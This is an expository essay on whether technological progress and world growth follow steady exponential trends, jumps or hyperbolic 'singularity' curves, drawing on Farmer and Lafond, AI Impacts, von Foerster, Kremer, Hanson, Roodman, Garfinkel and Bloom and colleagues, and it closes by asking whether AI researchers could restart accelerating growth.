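Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four alternatives on 62 technologies, including chemicals, transistors, solar panels and beer. They fitted each formula to the data up to a past date, then compared its forecasts with later data. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that made cost depend only on annual output, to capture economies of scale, did worse over short periods. Another, which combined Wright's law with Moore's, fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so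 erratic that the researchers left it out of the final comparison.

Devendra Sahal had suggested an explanation for the near tie decades earlier. If total production grows exponentially at a rate g, Wright's law becomes Moore's law with m = wg. Nagy and colleagues found that total production did grow roughly exponentially in almost every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also gives Wright's law only a slight advantage, and the two laws usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts. It is therefore hard to tell from the historical record whether progress depends on time or on production. An industry whose output fell for a long time would be a better test, but the database has hardly any such industries.

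### How typical computing is

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) used a similar collection of 66 technologies, 53 of which had fallen in cost by a statistically significant amount. The table shows some of the paper's estimates, converted into yearly falls in cost.

| Technology | Fall in cost per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 10 months |
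| Hard disks | 44% | 14 months |
| Transistors | 39% | 17 months |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 36% | 18 months |
| Solar modules | 10% | 7 years |
| Cars (US) | 8% | 9 years |
| Polystyrene | 6% | 12 years |
| Milk (US) | 2% | 35 years |

Computing's curve has a typical shape, but computing has improved unusually fast. Only five of the 53 technologies, the first four in the table and laser diodes, improved by more than about 11% a year. The rest were far slower, and some technologies didn't improve at all. After inflation, coal costs about the same as it did in 1890, and the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States doubled or tripled.

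Christopher Magee, an engineer at MIT, and colleagues found the same pattern using technical performance as well as cost. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) reports that they fitted exponential trends to 71 metrics in 28 fields and found rates from about 3% to about 65% a year. Many technologies improve exponentially, at rates that differ widely between technologies but are mostly steady over a few decades.

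The evidence for steadiness comes from Farmer and Lafond's forecasts. They modeled each cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's change is the average rate plus a random shock, and later shocks don't systematically reverse earlier ones. The expected squared error then grows in proportion to τ + τ²/n, where τ is the number of years ahead being forecast and n is the number of past yearly changes used. The first term comes from accumulated shocks and the second from uncertainty about the true average rate. More than 6,000 test forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, followed this pattern once they allowed for the tendency of good and bad years to cluster. Using more past data reduced the errors, as expected if the underlying rates don't change much.

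For solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, the method gives a median forecast of about $0.15 for 2030. The 95% range runs from about $0.02 to $1.20, with about a 5% chance that the price doesn't fall. The median forecast for 2023 was about $0.39 in 2023 dollars, and the actual price, taken from a different data series, was $0.31. The simple extrapolation did well here, but its range of uncertainty was very wide.

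These tests also bear on whether progress in general is accelerating. If it were, forecasts that assume a constant rate would tend to be too pessimistic, especially over long periods. Farmer and Lafond found no clear bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, where they had less data, technology improved slightly more slowly than forecast. However, they note that studies of computing over more than about 50 years find faster-than-exponential improvement, so a constant rate may hold only for shorter periods.

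The data have obvious weaknesses. The researchers used whatever series they could find, and many of the chemical ones stop in 1972 because they come from a single book. Cost per unit doesn't reflect changes in quality, which were large for products such as televisions. People are also more likely to keep long records for a technology that succeeded.

Some trends are much less steady. In *From Sputnik to Starship*, Terzi and Nicoli (2026) collected data on more than 4,400 rocket launches and found that the average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit fell from $87,023 in 1960 to $3,868 in 2025, in constant dollars. The cost halved about every 14 years on average, but most of the early fall came during the race to the Moon. It then rose slightly and stayed roughly level until the early 1990s, before falling again.

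Wright's law fits the launch data slightly better than Moore's law, with costs falling 21% for each doubling of the total payload launched. The fall per doubling was 17% during the Cold War and 44% afterwards. Terzi and Nicoli suggest that the later arrival of private companies reduced costs more than competition between governments did. Overall, the cost of reaching orbit fell by about four-fifths over the same decades in which the distance record for crewed flight barely changed.

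### Sudden jumps

A smooth average could still hide occasional leaps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for leaps in 38 trends, including the flight records. It measures a leap by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. A new record of 800 is a gain of 200, or 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

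The group calls a discontinuity large if it is worth at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point broke from it. Both labels require judgement, especially the second. Of the 39 large discontinuities, only 14 were robust, and ten events produced those 14.

| Event | Year | Metric | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
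| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | height of an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | speed of crossing | 351 |
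| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | length of span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| R-7 missile | 1957 | speed of delivering a weapon | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | warmest superconductor | 140 |

Many of these jumps look smaller on a related metric. The first telegraph cable needed 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that they were more cost-effective. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high when the previous record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate, carried a small payload and wore out its barrels. Grace suggests such a gun may have been possible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

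Progress after a jump also varied. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discovery of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. In the century that began with Djoser's pyramid, Egyptian builders raised the record height from 62.5 metres to 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311.

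On average, large robust discontinuities accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend, or 38% in the trends that had at least one. The remaining progress came from smaller steps and from jumps that were harder to distinguish from the trend. AI Impacts treats these figures as a loose upper bound because it chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Some promising candidates had no jump equal to even ten years of progress, including the energy of particle accelerators, the ratings of chess programs, and deaths from syphilis after the introduction of penicillin.

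These results are evidence against expecting a sudden leap in any given technology, but they don't rule one out, since about a third of the trends had at least one large robust jump. The results also provide little evidence about a singularity in the sense of a rising growth rate, because growth can speed up enormously without a jump.

### The ship that arrived before the singularity

One trend in the survey did look hyperbolic. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) follows the largest warships of Britain's Royal Navy from 1637 to 1876. It mainly uses an old measure of cargo capacity, in tons, that shipbuilders calculated from a ship's length and width. The record was 1,883 tons in 1701, 2,530 in 1804, 3,104 in 1839 and 4,116 in 1859. The iron-hulled HMS *Warrior* reached 6,039 tons a year later.

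The warship tonnage series has many discontinuities when measured against straight-line growth up to 1804 and exponential growth after that. The *Warrior* alone was 77 years ahead. But 1 divided by the cube of the tonnage falls over time in nearly a straight line, as in the hyperbolic equation with B = 3, and no warship was more than ten years ahead of that curve. The line reaches zero in about 1869, when the equation gives a ship of infinite size.

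An observer in 1839 could already have used more than a century of data to calculate a ship-size singularity 40 years ahead. A line through the records of 1701 and 1839 alone reaches zero, the point of the singularity, in about 1879. It gives 2,513 tons for 1804, within 1% of the real figure, and would have fitted the data better than an exponential.

The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern* to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling. When it launched in 1858, it had about six times the volume of any other ship afloat. AI Impacts calculates that it measured 22,990 tons, which put it 416 years ahead of the exponential trend for warships. It was only 11 years ahead of the hyperbolic trend, but no ship could have been further ahead, because that trend reached infinity 11 years after the launch.

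The *Great Eastern* was 692 feet long, a size that depended on iron. The longest wooden warships of the time, at about 335 feet, strained so badly that their seams opened. In this case, iron took over just as wood reached its limit, much as Kurzweil describes for computing.

Demand didn't keep up. There were never enough passengers for Australia, and the owners seem never to have filled the holds. An American voyage took in $120,000, when the company had expected $700,000. The owners eventually sold the ship, which later laid the second transatlantic telegraph cable and so had a part in two of the ten events in the table.

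Nobody built a ship longer than the *Great Eastern* until the *Oceanic* in 1899, or one of greater tonnage until the *Celtic* in 1901. According to The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size*, the *City of Paris*, a large liner of 1889, measured 10,499 gross tons against the *Great Eastern*'s 18,915. The supposed singularity fell in the middle of the period between the *Great Britain* of 1845 and the *City of Paris*. Over that period, the size of these liners doubled about every 26 years, leaving out the *Great Eastern*.

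The result here also depends on the metric. In *Discontinuous Progress*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere measured ships by length and found that the *Great Eastern* was only about 40 years ahead. It was almost twice as long as earlier ships, but doubling a ship's length, width and depth multiplies its volume by eight.

The hyperbola did give some warning of the 1860s, when the warship record more than doubled in eight years. An exponential fitted to the records before 1840 would have given none. But the hyperbola gave no indication of where growth would stop. AI Impacts doesn't know why the trend was hyperbolic. A large ship did little to help a shipyard build a larger one, so there was no obvious feedback to keep the growth rate rising.

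## World population and output

Population may contribute to its own growth in a way that ship size does not, because more people can have more ideas about how to grow food. World population and output are also the clearest examples of series whose growth rate rose for thousands of years, so they provide the strongest historical case for a singularity.

### The doomsday equation

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of past population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this equation to them:

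N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people, t is the year and 2026.87 is 13 November 2026. This is hyperbolic growth with B at about 1, so the population's growth rate is roughly proportional to its size. The margin of error on the date was 5.5 years either way, too wide to identify a particular day, so the choice of a Friday the 13th was a joke.

Von Foerster and colleagues started from an imaginary paradise with unlimited food, where each person adds the same number of descendants on average and the population grows exponentially. In most species, crowding makes individuals compete, so growth slows as numbers rise and the population follows an S-curve. The researchers argued that people differ because they communicate and can form coalitions, until humanity acts almost like a single player in a game against nature. Because a bigger coalition may be more effective,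 they let the growth rate rise with population and estimated from the data how fast it rises.

The typical error of the fit was about 7%. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have used the equation and the evidence of his time to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The equation is less accurate for the distant past, giving a population of one person 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

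The table compares the equation's results with later estimates, in billions of people. The estimates for AD 1 and 1700 come from the historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and those for later years come from the United Nations (UN).

| Date | Equation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1700 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
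| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

The last estimate extends the UN projections in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which give 8.30 billion people for July. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for the same month. The equation gave about 205 billion for the start of 2026.

For three decades after 1960, world population stayed ahead of the equation's predictions. In 1987 the journal *Science*, which had published the original paper, ran an item titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", according to a list kept by the cybernetician Stuart Umpleby. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that population fell behind the predictions around 1993.

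The growth rate had peaked much earlier, in 1963, at over 2% a year, according to *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026). The equation gave only about 1.5% for that year. Its rate kept rising while the actual rate fell, and the two crossed in the mid-1970s. The actual population stayed above the equation's figure for nearly 20 more years. Anyone who checked only the total would have thought the theory was doing well for 30 years after the growth rate peaked.

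Some readers think it is unfair to call von Foerster's paper a failed prediction. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues that he was writing tongue in cheek and expected something to hold population down. His paper does propose a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate by about half to keep families at just over two children. The world's birth rate has since fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level without any such central control. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, October 2026) reports that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about too few births.

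Even allowing for the joke, the equation was a poor forecast. It fitted nearly two thousand years of population data but did not predict that the growth rate would peak three years after publication.

### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for this kind of growth in 1993. It has four steps:

1. More people have more ideas. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something useful, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions.
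2. Ideas raise output everywhere. Only one farmer can use a plough at a time, but any number can use the design.
3. Extra output feeds extra people. In a poor farming society, Kremer assumed, families grow until income per person is back at subsistence level.
4. The larger population has still more ideas, and the loop starts again at a faster rate.

A small model shows why this gives hyperbolic growth. Let output be A × P^(2/3), where A is the level of technology and P is population. The exponent is below 1 because more people have to share the same land. Income per person is then A / P^(1/3). For income to stay at subsistence level, P^(1/3) must rise in proportion to A, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

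Suppose 100 million people improve technology by 0.01% a year. Their population then grows by 0.03% a year. Once there are 200 million people, they improve technology by 0.02% a year and the population grows by 0.06%. The growth rate has doubled along with the population, as in von Foerster's equation.

Kremer tested the idea on population estimates going back a million years. His estimate of B for the data up to 1960 was 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, according to Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the technical paper behind *Modeling the Human Trajectory*.

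Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If population drives invention, the regions with more land and people should have advanced further. By about 1500, the Old World had the densest population and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The people of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out long before. This comparison seems to be better evidence that population drives invention than the growth of the world total, which can have many causes. But it covers only five regions, which also differed in climate, crops and the animals people could tame. Population also can't fully explain invention, because ancient Greece and Renaissance Italy were small but produced far more than their share of it.

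The singularity also depends on a technical choice in the model. Kremer adapted a model by the demographer Ronald Lee, in which growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology. Lee's equations give double exponential growth, which stays finite, while Kremer's reach infinity in a finite time. Estimates of ancient population are so rough that they could hardly show which model is right.

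### Hanson's growth modes

In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson modeled the same history with a combination of exponential curves instead of a smoothly rising growth rate. He fitted the curves to two million years of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Each curve represents a way of living, or "growth mode". Output doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry.

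In a sum of exponentials, total growth speeds up when a faster-growing mode overtakes a slower one. Suppose industry makes up 1% of an economy and doubles every 15 years, while farming makes up the rest and doubles every 900. At first the total grows at almost the farming rate. Industry catches up with farming after about a century and then largely determines the total's growth rate. On a chart covering thousands of years, that century looks like a sudden jump. Taken literally, the sum implies that industry existed two million years ago on an impossibly small scale, so it works better as a description than as an explanation.

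The world economy grew about 280 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 60 times as fast under industry as under farming. If another such change sped up growth by a factor in that range, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. If it doubled every three months, output would be 16 times as large after one year.

Two earlier transitions are very little evidence about whether there will be a third, or how large it would be. The 15-year doubling time also looks fast now. It means growth of about 4.7% a year, whereas Roodman finds that output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

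Hanson's approach also allows for a singularity. If each new mode grows many times faster than the last and arrives after a similar number of doublings, the modes come at shorter and shorter intervals. Roodman points out that such a series would reach infinity at a finite date, even though growth within each mode is only exponential.

### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman chose output instead of population because he thought it a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. His series starts in 10,000 BC, when an estimated 4 million people lived on about $400 a year each in 1990 dollars, for a total of $1.6 billion. It ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019.

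Earlier researchers had mostly drawn a smooth curve through such data. Roodman added chance to the equation:

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shock

Here y is gross world product, s measures how much of it people reinvest and how productively, and δ covers gradual losses, such as forgotten skills and worn-out equipment. A shock, such as a plague, lowers y, which also slows later growth. In the model, bad luck in ancient times can delay an industrial revolution by centuries.

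Roodman's model includes chance, so an explosion is not inevitable, and he hoped the model would make one merely possible. But starting from output in 2019, the fitted model gives a probability of only about 1 in 10^69 that output never becomes infinite. The median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so every doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%.

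The 16-year margin leaves out uncertainty about whether the model itself is right. Changing the data or the cut-off date moves the median considerably.

| Data used | B | Median date of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BC, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From 1 million BC, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BC, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
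| The preferred series, stopped in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| Another economist's series, stopped in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

A forecaster using the preferred series in 2000 would have expected the explosion in 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data delayed the forecast date by 16 years, to 2047. The date in the last row has already passed.

Recent growth has been much slower than the model implies. The smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047 has output growing by about 6% a year in 2019 and about 9% in 2026. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the economist Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, calculates that the model gives a 50% chance of growth reaching 30% a year by 2043.

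Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to the data before each date and then forecasting the next figure. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were above the 90th. The four figures since 1990 were all low relative to the forecasts. Random errors would mix high and low results, so several misses in a row in the same direction suggest that the industrial revolution broke with the earlier pattern and that recent growth has broken with it again.

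The model does even worse with income per person. When the model is fitted to that series, its typical simulated history explodes by 6600 BC. This matters because income per person is closer to what people mean by technological progress than total output is. For most of history, total output grew mainly because the population did.

Still, Roodman has a theoretical reason for taking the acceleration seriously. In a simple example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Each generation adds to every input an amount equal to its output. If technology stays fixed, the other inputs go from 1 to 2 to 4, and so does output, which is ordinary exponential growth. If research improves technology at the same pace, technology also reaches 2, and output rises fourfold to 2 × 2 = 4. The next generation adds 4 to each input, making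 6, and output rises ninefold to 6 × 6 = 36.

Standard growth models avoid explosive growth by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the economy does. Roodman argues that these models produce steady growth only because economists assume it. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to models of explosive growth, whose results depend on assumptions about how hard each new idea is to find. Roodman also ran a simulation in which economic activity used up natural resources. Growth accelerated as before, then resources collapsed and output fell to almost nothing. He takes the infinities in his models as a sign that the human system is unstable and could either grow explosively or collapse.

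### Why the acceleration stopped

In *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) attributes the recent slowdown to a broken link in Kremer's loop. The world economy's doubling time had been shrinking for most of history, but it stopped shrinking around 1960, about when population growth peaked. Alexander credits most of the ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

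For most of history, better technology led to more people living at roughly the same low income. When a region did become richer, the gain seldom lasted. The Black Death raised incomes in Europe by leaving survivors with more land each, but in southern Europe incomes fell again as the population recovered. Christiano suggests that output eventually began to grow faster than the population physically could, so some of the added output had to go into higher incomes.

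Although richer parents could afford more children, they had fewer, partly because education and time away from work made each child more expensive. Worldwide, births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in the late 2010s. Output kept growing, but the growth no longer increased the population at the old rate. It went into machines such as tractors, which, as Alexander notes, "can't invent things".

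In this account, the industrial revolution didn't necessarily push total output above its old path. Its main effect was to turn population growth into growth in income per person. Roodman's tests count against the first claim, since output in the nineteenth century was well above what earlier data implied.

The date of 1960 also fits the world better than it fits the countries where most new technology came from. Alexander notes that Britain left its accelerating path around 1850 to 1900, when its birth rate fell. In the United States, income per person has grown an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, while population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Americans also use ideas from abroad, and a larger share of people now work in research, which can make up for slower population growth for a time. American progress should have slowed a great deal if ideas depended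 only on a country's own population.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that the same theory can explain both the long acceleration and about 150 years of steady growth in income per person in the leading economies. If new ideas get harder to find, income growth stays steady only if the population grows steadily, and it accelerates only if the population grows faster as output rises. Once rising incomes no longer led families to have more children, these models would predict steady growth at most, which is consistent with growth in the leading economies not having risen since about 1880.

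This explanation seems better than the alternatives because it identifies a part of the loop that people can observe changing. But writers worked it out after the growth rate stopped rising, so it has not yet passed the harder test of predicting a change.

The link is unlikely to recover by itself, because world population is expected to peak this century. The United Nations (2024) projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and the U.S. Census Bureau projects a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092.

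### How much the ancient data can show

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, questioned whether growth had accelerated steadily before the industrial revolution. He argued mainly that estimates of ancient population are too rough to distinguish a smooth hyperbola from long periods of roughly constant growth with a few jumps between them.

Historians have some evidence for early population figures, including Chinese and Roman censuses and estimates of how many people a given type of farming can feed. But many published series copy or adjust one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. One set of error ranges Roodman uses is ±1% for 2000, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for AD 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BC.

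Those margins are large enough to change the shape of the curve. In McEvedy and Jones's figures, population grows from 170 million in AD 1 to 610 million in 1700. At that rate, it would have risen about 1,800-fold over the previous 10,000 years. The estimates show only a 42-fold rise, from 4 million, so growth seems to have sped up a lot. But if the true figure for AD 1 was 75% higher, at the edge of its error range, it would be about 300 million. The later growth rate would then imply a 68-fold rise over the earlier period, close to the 74-fold rise in the revised figures, and the acceleration would disappear.

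Output is even harder to estimate. In the Maddison series, a widely used set of historical income estimates, average world income fell slightly between AD 1 and 1000 and then rose strongly by 1500. In the economist Brad DeLong's series, most of the rise came before 1000, and very little came between 1000 and 1500. For dates without an income estimate, Roodman assumed that income rose along with population. This assumption is reasonable, but it builds part of the pattern into the data.

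The oldest population figures are the least reliable. Hanson dismissed Kremer's earliest numbers as "forty year old speculations" and preferred a newer estimate of half a million people for the period between 500,000 and a million years ago. Roodman found that the land area and population density given in that estimate's source multiply to about 9.7 million.

Garfinkel fitted a growth equation to population up to 1700 and got a range for B of about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, so those data are compatible with plain exponential growth. He also cited studies that use radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites as a rough guide to population. These studies suggest separate surges in different regions, often linked to intensive farming. However, other archaeologists doubt the method, and it isn't always clear when intensive farming began.

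He also found the jumps plausible for historical reasons. Hunters who move around can't accumulate much livestock or equipment, but farmers can. Farming societies relied on muscle, wind and wood for energy, while industrial ones burn coal and oil and do organised research. In a model with one equation, all of these societies differ only in size. But many of these changes happened gradually and at different times, and a long list of separate causes explains continuous change better than it explains a jump.

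Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, as in Kremer's work, although any B above zero is enough for a singularity. He accepted that growth may have come in bursts, since his own model had failed to predict the industrial revolution. But he didn't think bursts made another acceleration less likely, because Hanson's bursts also lead to extremely fast growth if they continue.

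Roodman is right about the mathematics, but a forecast depends heavily on the size of B. In the hyperbolic equation, the time left before the singularity is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. With growth at 2.5% a year, the singularity is 40 years away if B is 1 and 400 years away if B is 0.1. Garfinkel's range includes values close to Roodman's and values that would make the singularity too remote to matter to anyone alive, and the data from before 1700 can't settle the disagreement.

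### Growth in 2026, and AI in place of people

World output grew by an estimated 3.0% in 2025, according to Zawya's *UN cuts global growth forecast to 2.5%, blames Middle East crisis*. The United Nations' *World Economic Situation and Prospects as of mid-2026* (2026) forecasts growth of 2.5% in 2026 and 2.8% in 2027. It attributes much of the weakness to conflict in the Middle East and higher energy prices, and says investment in AI partly offsets it.

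Statistics Times gives population growth of 0.83% for 2026, which leaves about 1.7% growth in output per person. At 2.5% to 3% a year, the world economy doubles every 23 to 28 years. These rates aren't strictly comparable with Roodman's series, which gives more weight to fast-growing poorer countries, but they are far below the 9% on the curve to 2047. AI has not yet made world economic growth accelerate again.

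Alexander suggests that AI could replace people in Kremer's loop, so that money could again produce more researchers. Higher output would pay for more computers, the computers would run more AI researchers, and their discoveries would raise output further. This would require AI that can do research itself. Replying to a reader who expected AI mainly to make human researchers more productive, Alexander doubted that this would be enough. If one AI system doubles a scientist's progress, a second may not triple it, so the number of people would still limit growth.

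If AI only restored the old loop in 2026, with Roodman's B of 0.55 and growth starting at 2.5% to 3% a year, output in the equation would reach infinity between about 2087 and 2099. That is at least 40 years later than Roodman's median, because of the decades of slow growth. But the historical value of B comes from a world in which every new researcher took about 20 years to grow up. Developers can copy software much faster than that, so a loop that includes AI could run much faster than the old one.

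In Hanson's view, AI could start a new growth mode without gradual acceleration first. A largely automated sector that made up 1% of the economy and doubled every year would add only about one percentage point to world growth in its first year, but it would overtake the rest of the economy in about seven years. The early stage would be easy to miss in the world total, so ordinary growth figures for 2026 are weak evidence against such a change.

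If Garfinkel is right, the ancient record gives little reason to expect either outcome. Farming and industry may each have removed a particular obstacle to growth, and AI might remove another, but the timing of the first two wouldn't help predict when AI would do so. A forecast would have to rely on what AI can do in research and how much extra research it takes to keep technology improving.

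## Research effort and its results

From the early 1970s to the 2010s, chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, and they kept employing more people to do it. A graph of transistor counts doesn't show this extra work, but it matters for any forecast, because a trend that needs more and more researchers will slow down if their number stops growing.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures the extra work as a fall in research productivity, which it defines as a technology's percentage growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. To count researchers, the paper divides spending on research and development (R&D) by the average earnings of college graduates, which converts laboratories and equipment into an equivalent number of people. A field that spends $100 million a year when graduates earn $50,000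 a year has 2,000 "effective researchers". If that number doubles to 4,000 while the technology keeps improving by 10% a year, research productivity has halved.

### Chips, crops, drugs and the US economy

| Measure | Period | Research effort | Result | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | steady growth of about 35% a year | 18-fold |
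| Yields of four US crops | 1969–2009 | up 6- to 24-fold | steady growth of about 1.5% a year | 6- to 24-fold |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | up 9-fold | approvals less than doubled | 5-fold |
| Productivity of the US economy | since the 1930s | up more than 20-fold | growth slowed by almost half | about 40-fold |

The last row uses total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more labour and more capital don't explain. The Asterisk essay *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* rejects the paper's conclusion but accepts that research effort rose much faster than its measured results.

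The drug figures come from Bloom and colleagues' *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019). They count only new substances, not versions of existing drugs. Research productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007 and then partly recovered, and 2014 and 2015 were two of the best years on record for approvals. A simple count gives a drug taken by millions the same weight as one that hardly anyone needs, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at years of life saved from particular diseases, measuring research effort by scientific articles or clinical trials. A review published by the OECD reports that here too, a constant amount of research brought smaller and smaller gains.

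The results don't depend much on the method of converting research spending into a number of researchers. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, which would make graduate wages a poor guide to the cost of a good researcher. When Bloom and colleagues added one percentage point a year to wage growth to allow for this, research productivity still fell by 5.8% a year for chips and 4.1% for the US economy. Cotton is a partial exception to the decline, since its research productivity rises under one of the two ways of counting cotton research.

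Chips look like one of the worst cases of research getting harder because their technology improved so quickly. Each step made the next only slightly harder, but the industry took so many steps that the total increase in difficulty was large. The returns to research, meaning the number of doublings in output for each doubling of research effort, are about 5 for chip density and about a third for US productivity.

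### If research effort stopped growing

Suppose chip density grows by 35% a year with continuous compounding, research effort grows by 7% a year, and research productivity falls by 7% a year. The growth in effort offsets the fall in productivity, so density keeps doubling about every two years, and a chart of density doesn't show that productivity is falling.

In the model behind these estimates, research productivity falls as the technology advances, regardless of the date. If A is the level of technology and H the number of researchers, the growth rate of A is δH/A^β, where δ is a constant and β measures how quickly progress gets harder. For chips, β is about 0.2, the inverse of the returns to research. If H stays fixed from year 0, the growth rate after t years is 35% divided by (1 + 0.07t), and density is (1 + 0.07t)^5 times its starting level.

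| Year | Researchers, if growing | Density, if researchers grow | Density, if researchers stay fixed | Growth rate, if researchers stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 35% |
| 10 | 2 | 33 | 14 | 21% |
| 20 | 4 | 1,100 | 80 | 15% |
| 40 | 16 | 1.2 million | 790 | 9% |

With a fixed staff, chip density keeps growing, but no longer geometrically. The growth rate halves in about 14 years, and after 40 years density takes seven and a half years to double instead of two. At year 10 the slowdown is still small enough that people could mistake it for a temporary lull.

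Research effort cannot grow faster than the population forever unless machines can do research. The number of researchers in OECD countries rose 3.4-fold between 1981 and 2015, or by about 3.7% a year, which is more than four times the current growth rate of world population. Countries achieved this by moving a larger share of their workers into research, and that share has a limit.

### Harder to find, or harder to use?

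Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark for "harder". The choice of benchmark matters a great deal for chips. A chip in 2014 had about a million times as many transistors as one in 1971, so the number of transistors added per researcher rose sharply. The choice matters little for crops, because yields only about doubled between 1960 and 2015 while research effort rose at least sixfold. The drug figures already use a plain count. Percentage growth is still the right benchmark for testing whether progress is geometric.

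*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) poses a stronger challenge. Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth, so anything else that slows growth looks like a shortage of ideas. Fort and colleagues counted ideas more directly, by linking US patents to census records of private firms from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10% more on R&D than usual got about 2.6% more patents. By the mid-2010s, such a firm got about 4.8% more. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken over time.

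Because a rise in patents could mean only more trivial ones, Fort and colleagues also counted "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Asterisk reports that firms produced three times as many breakthrough patents per R&D dollar as in 1977. The researchers acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that unpatented ideas might matter more for growth and be getting scarcer.

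The two groups also measure different things, so both could be right. Suppose ten researchers add ten ideas a year to a stock of 100, so that the stock grows by 10% a year. If they still add ten ideas a year when the stock reaches 200, it grows by only 5%. Each researcher produces as many ideas as before, but research productivity, which Bloom and colleagues define as percentage growth per researcher, has halved. A modest rise in patents per dollar is therefore compatible with a large fall in research productivity.

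Asterisk attributes the slowdown to markets. Productive firms now win customers from less productive ones more slowly than they used to, and the stock market puts a lower value on the average new patent. This could explain weak growth in the economy as a whole, or even in crop yields if farmers were slow to buy better seed. It is a poor explanation for chips, because their density is a technical measurement and manufacturers competed fiercely to raise it.

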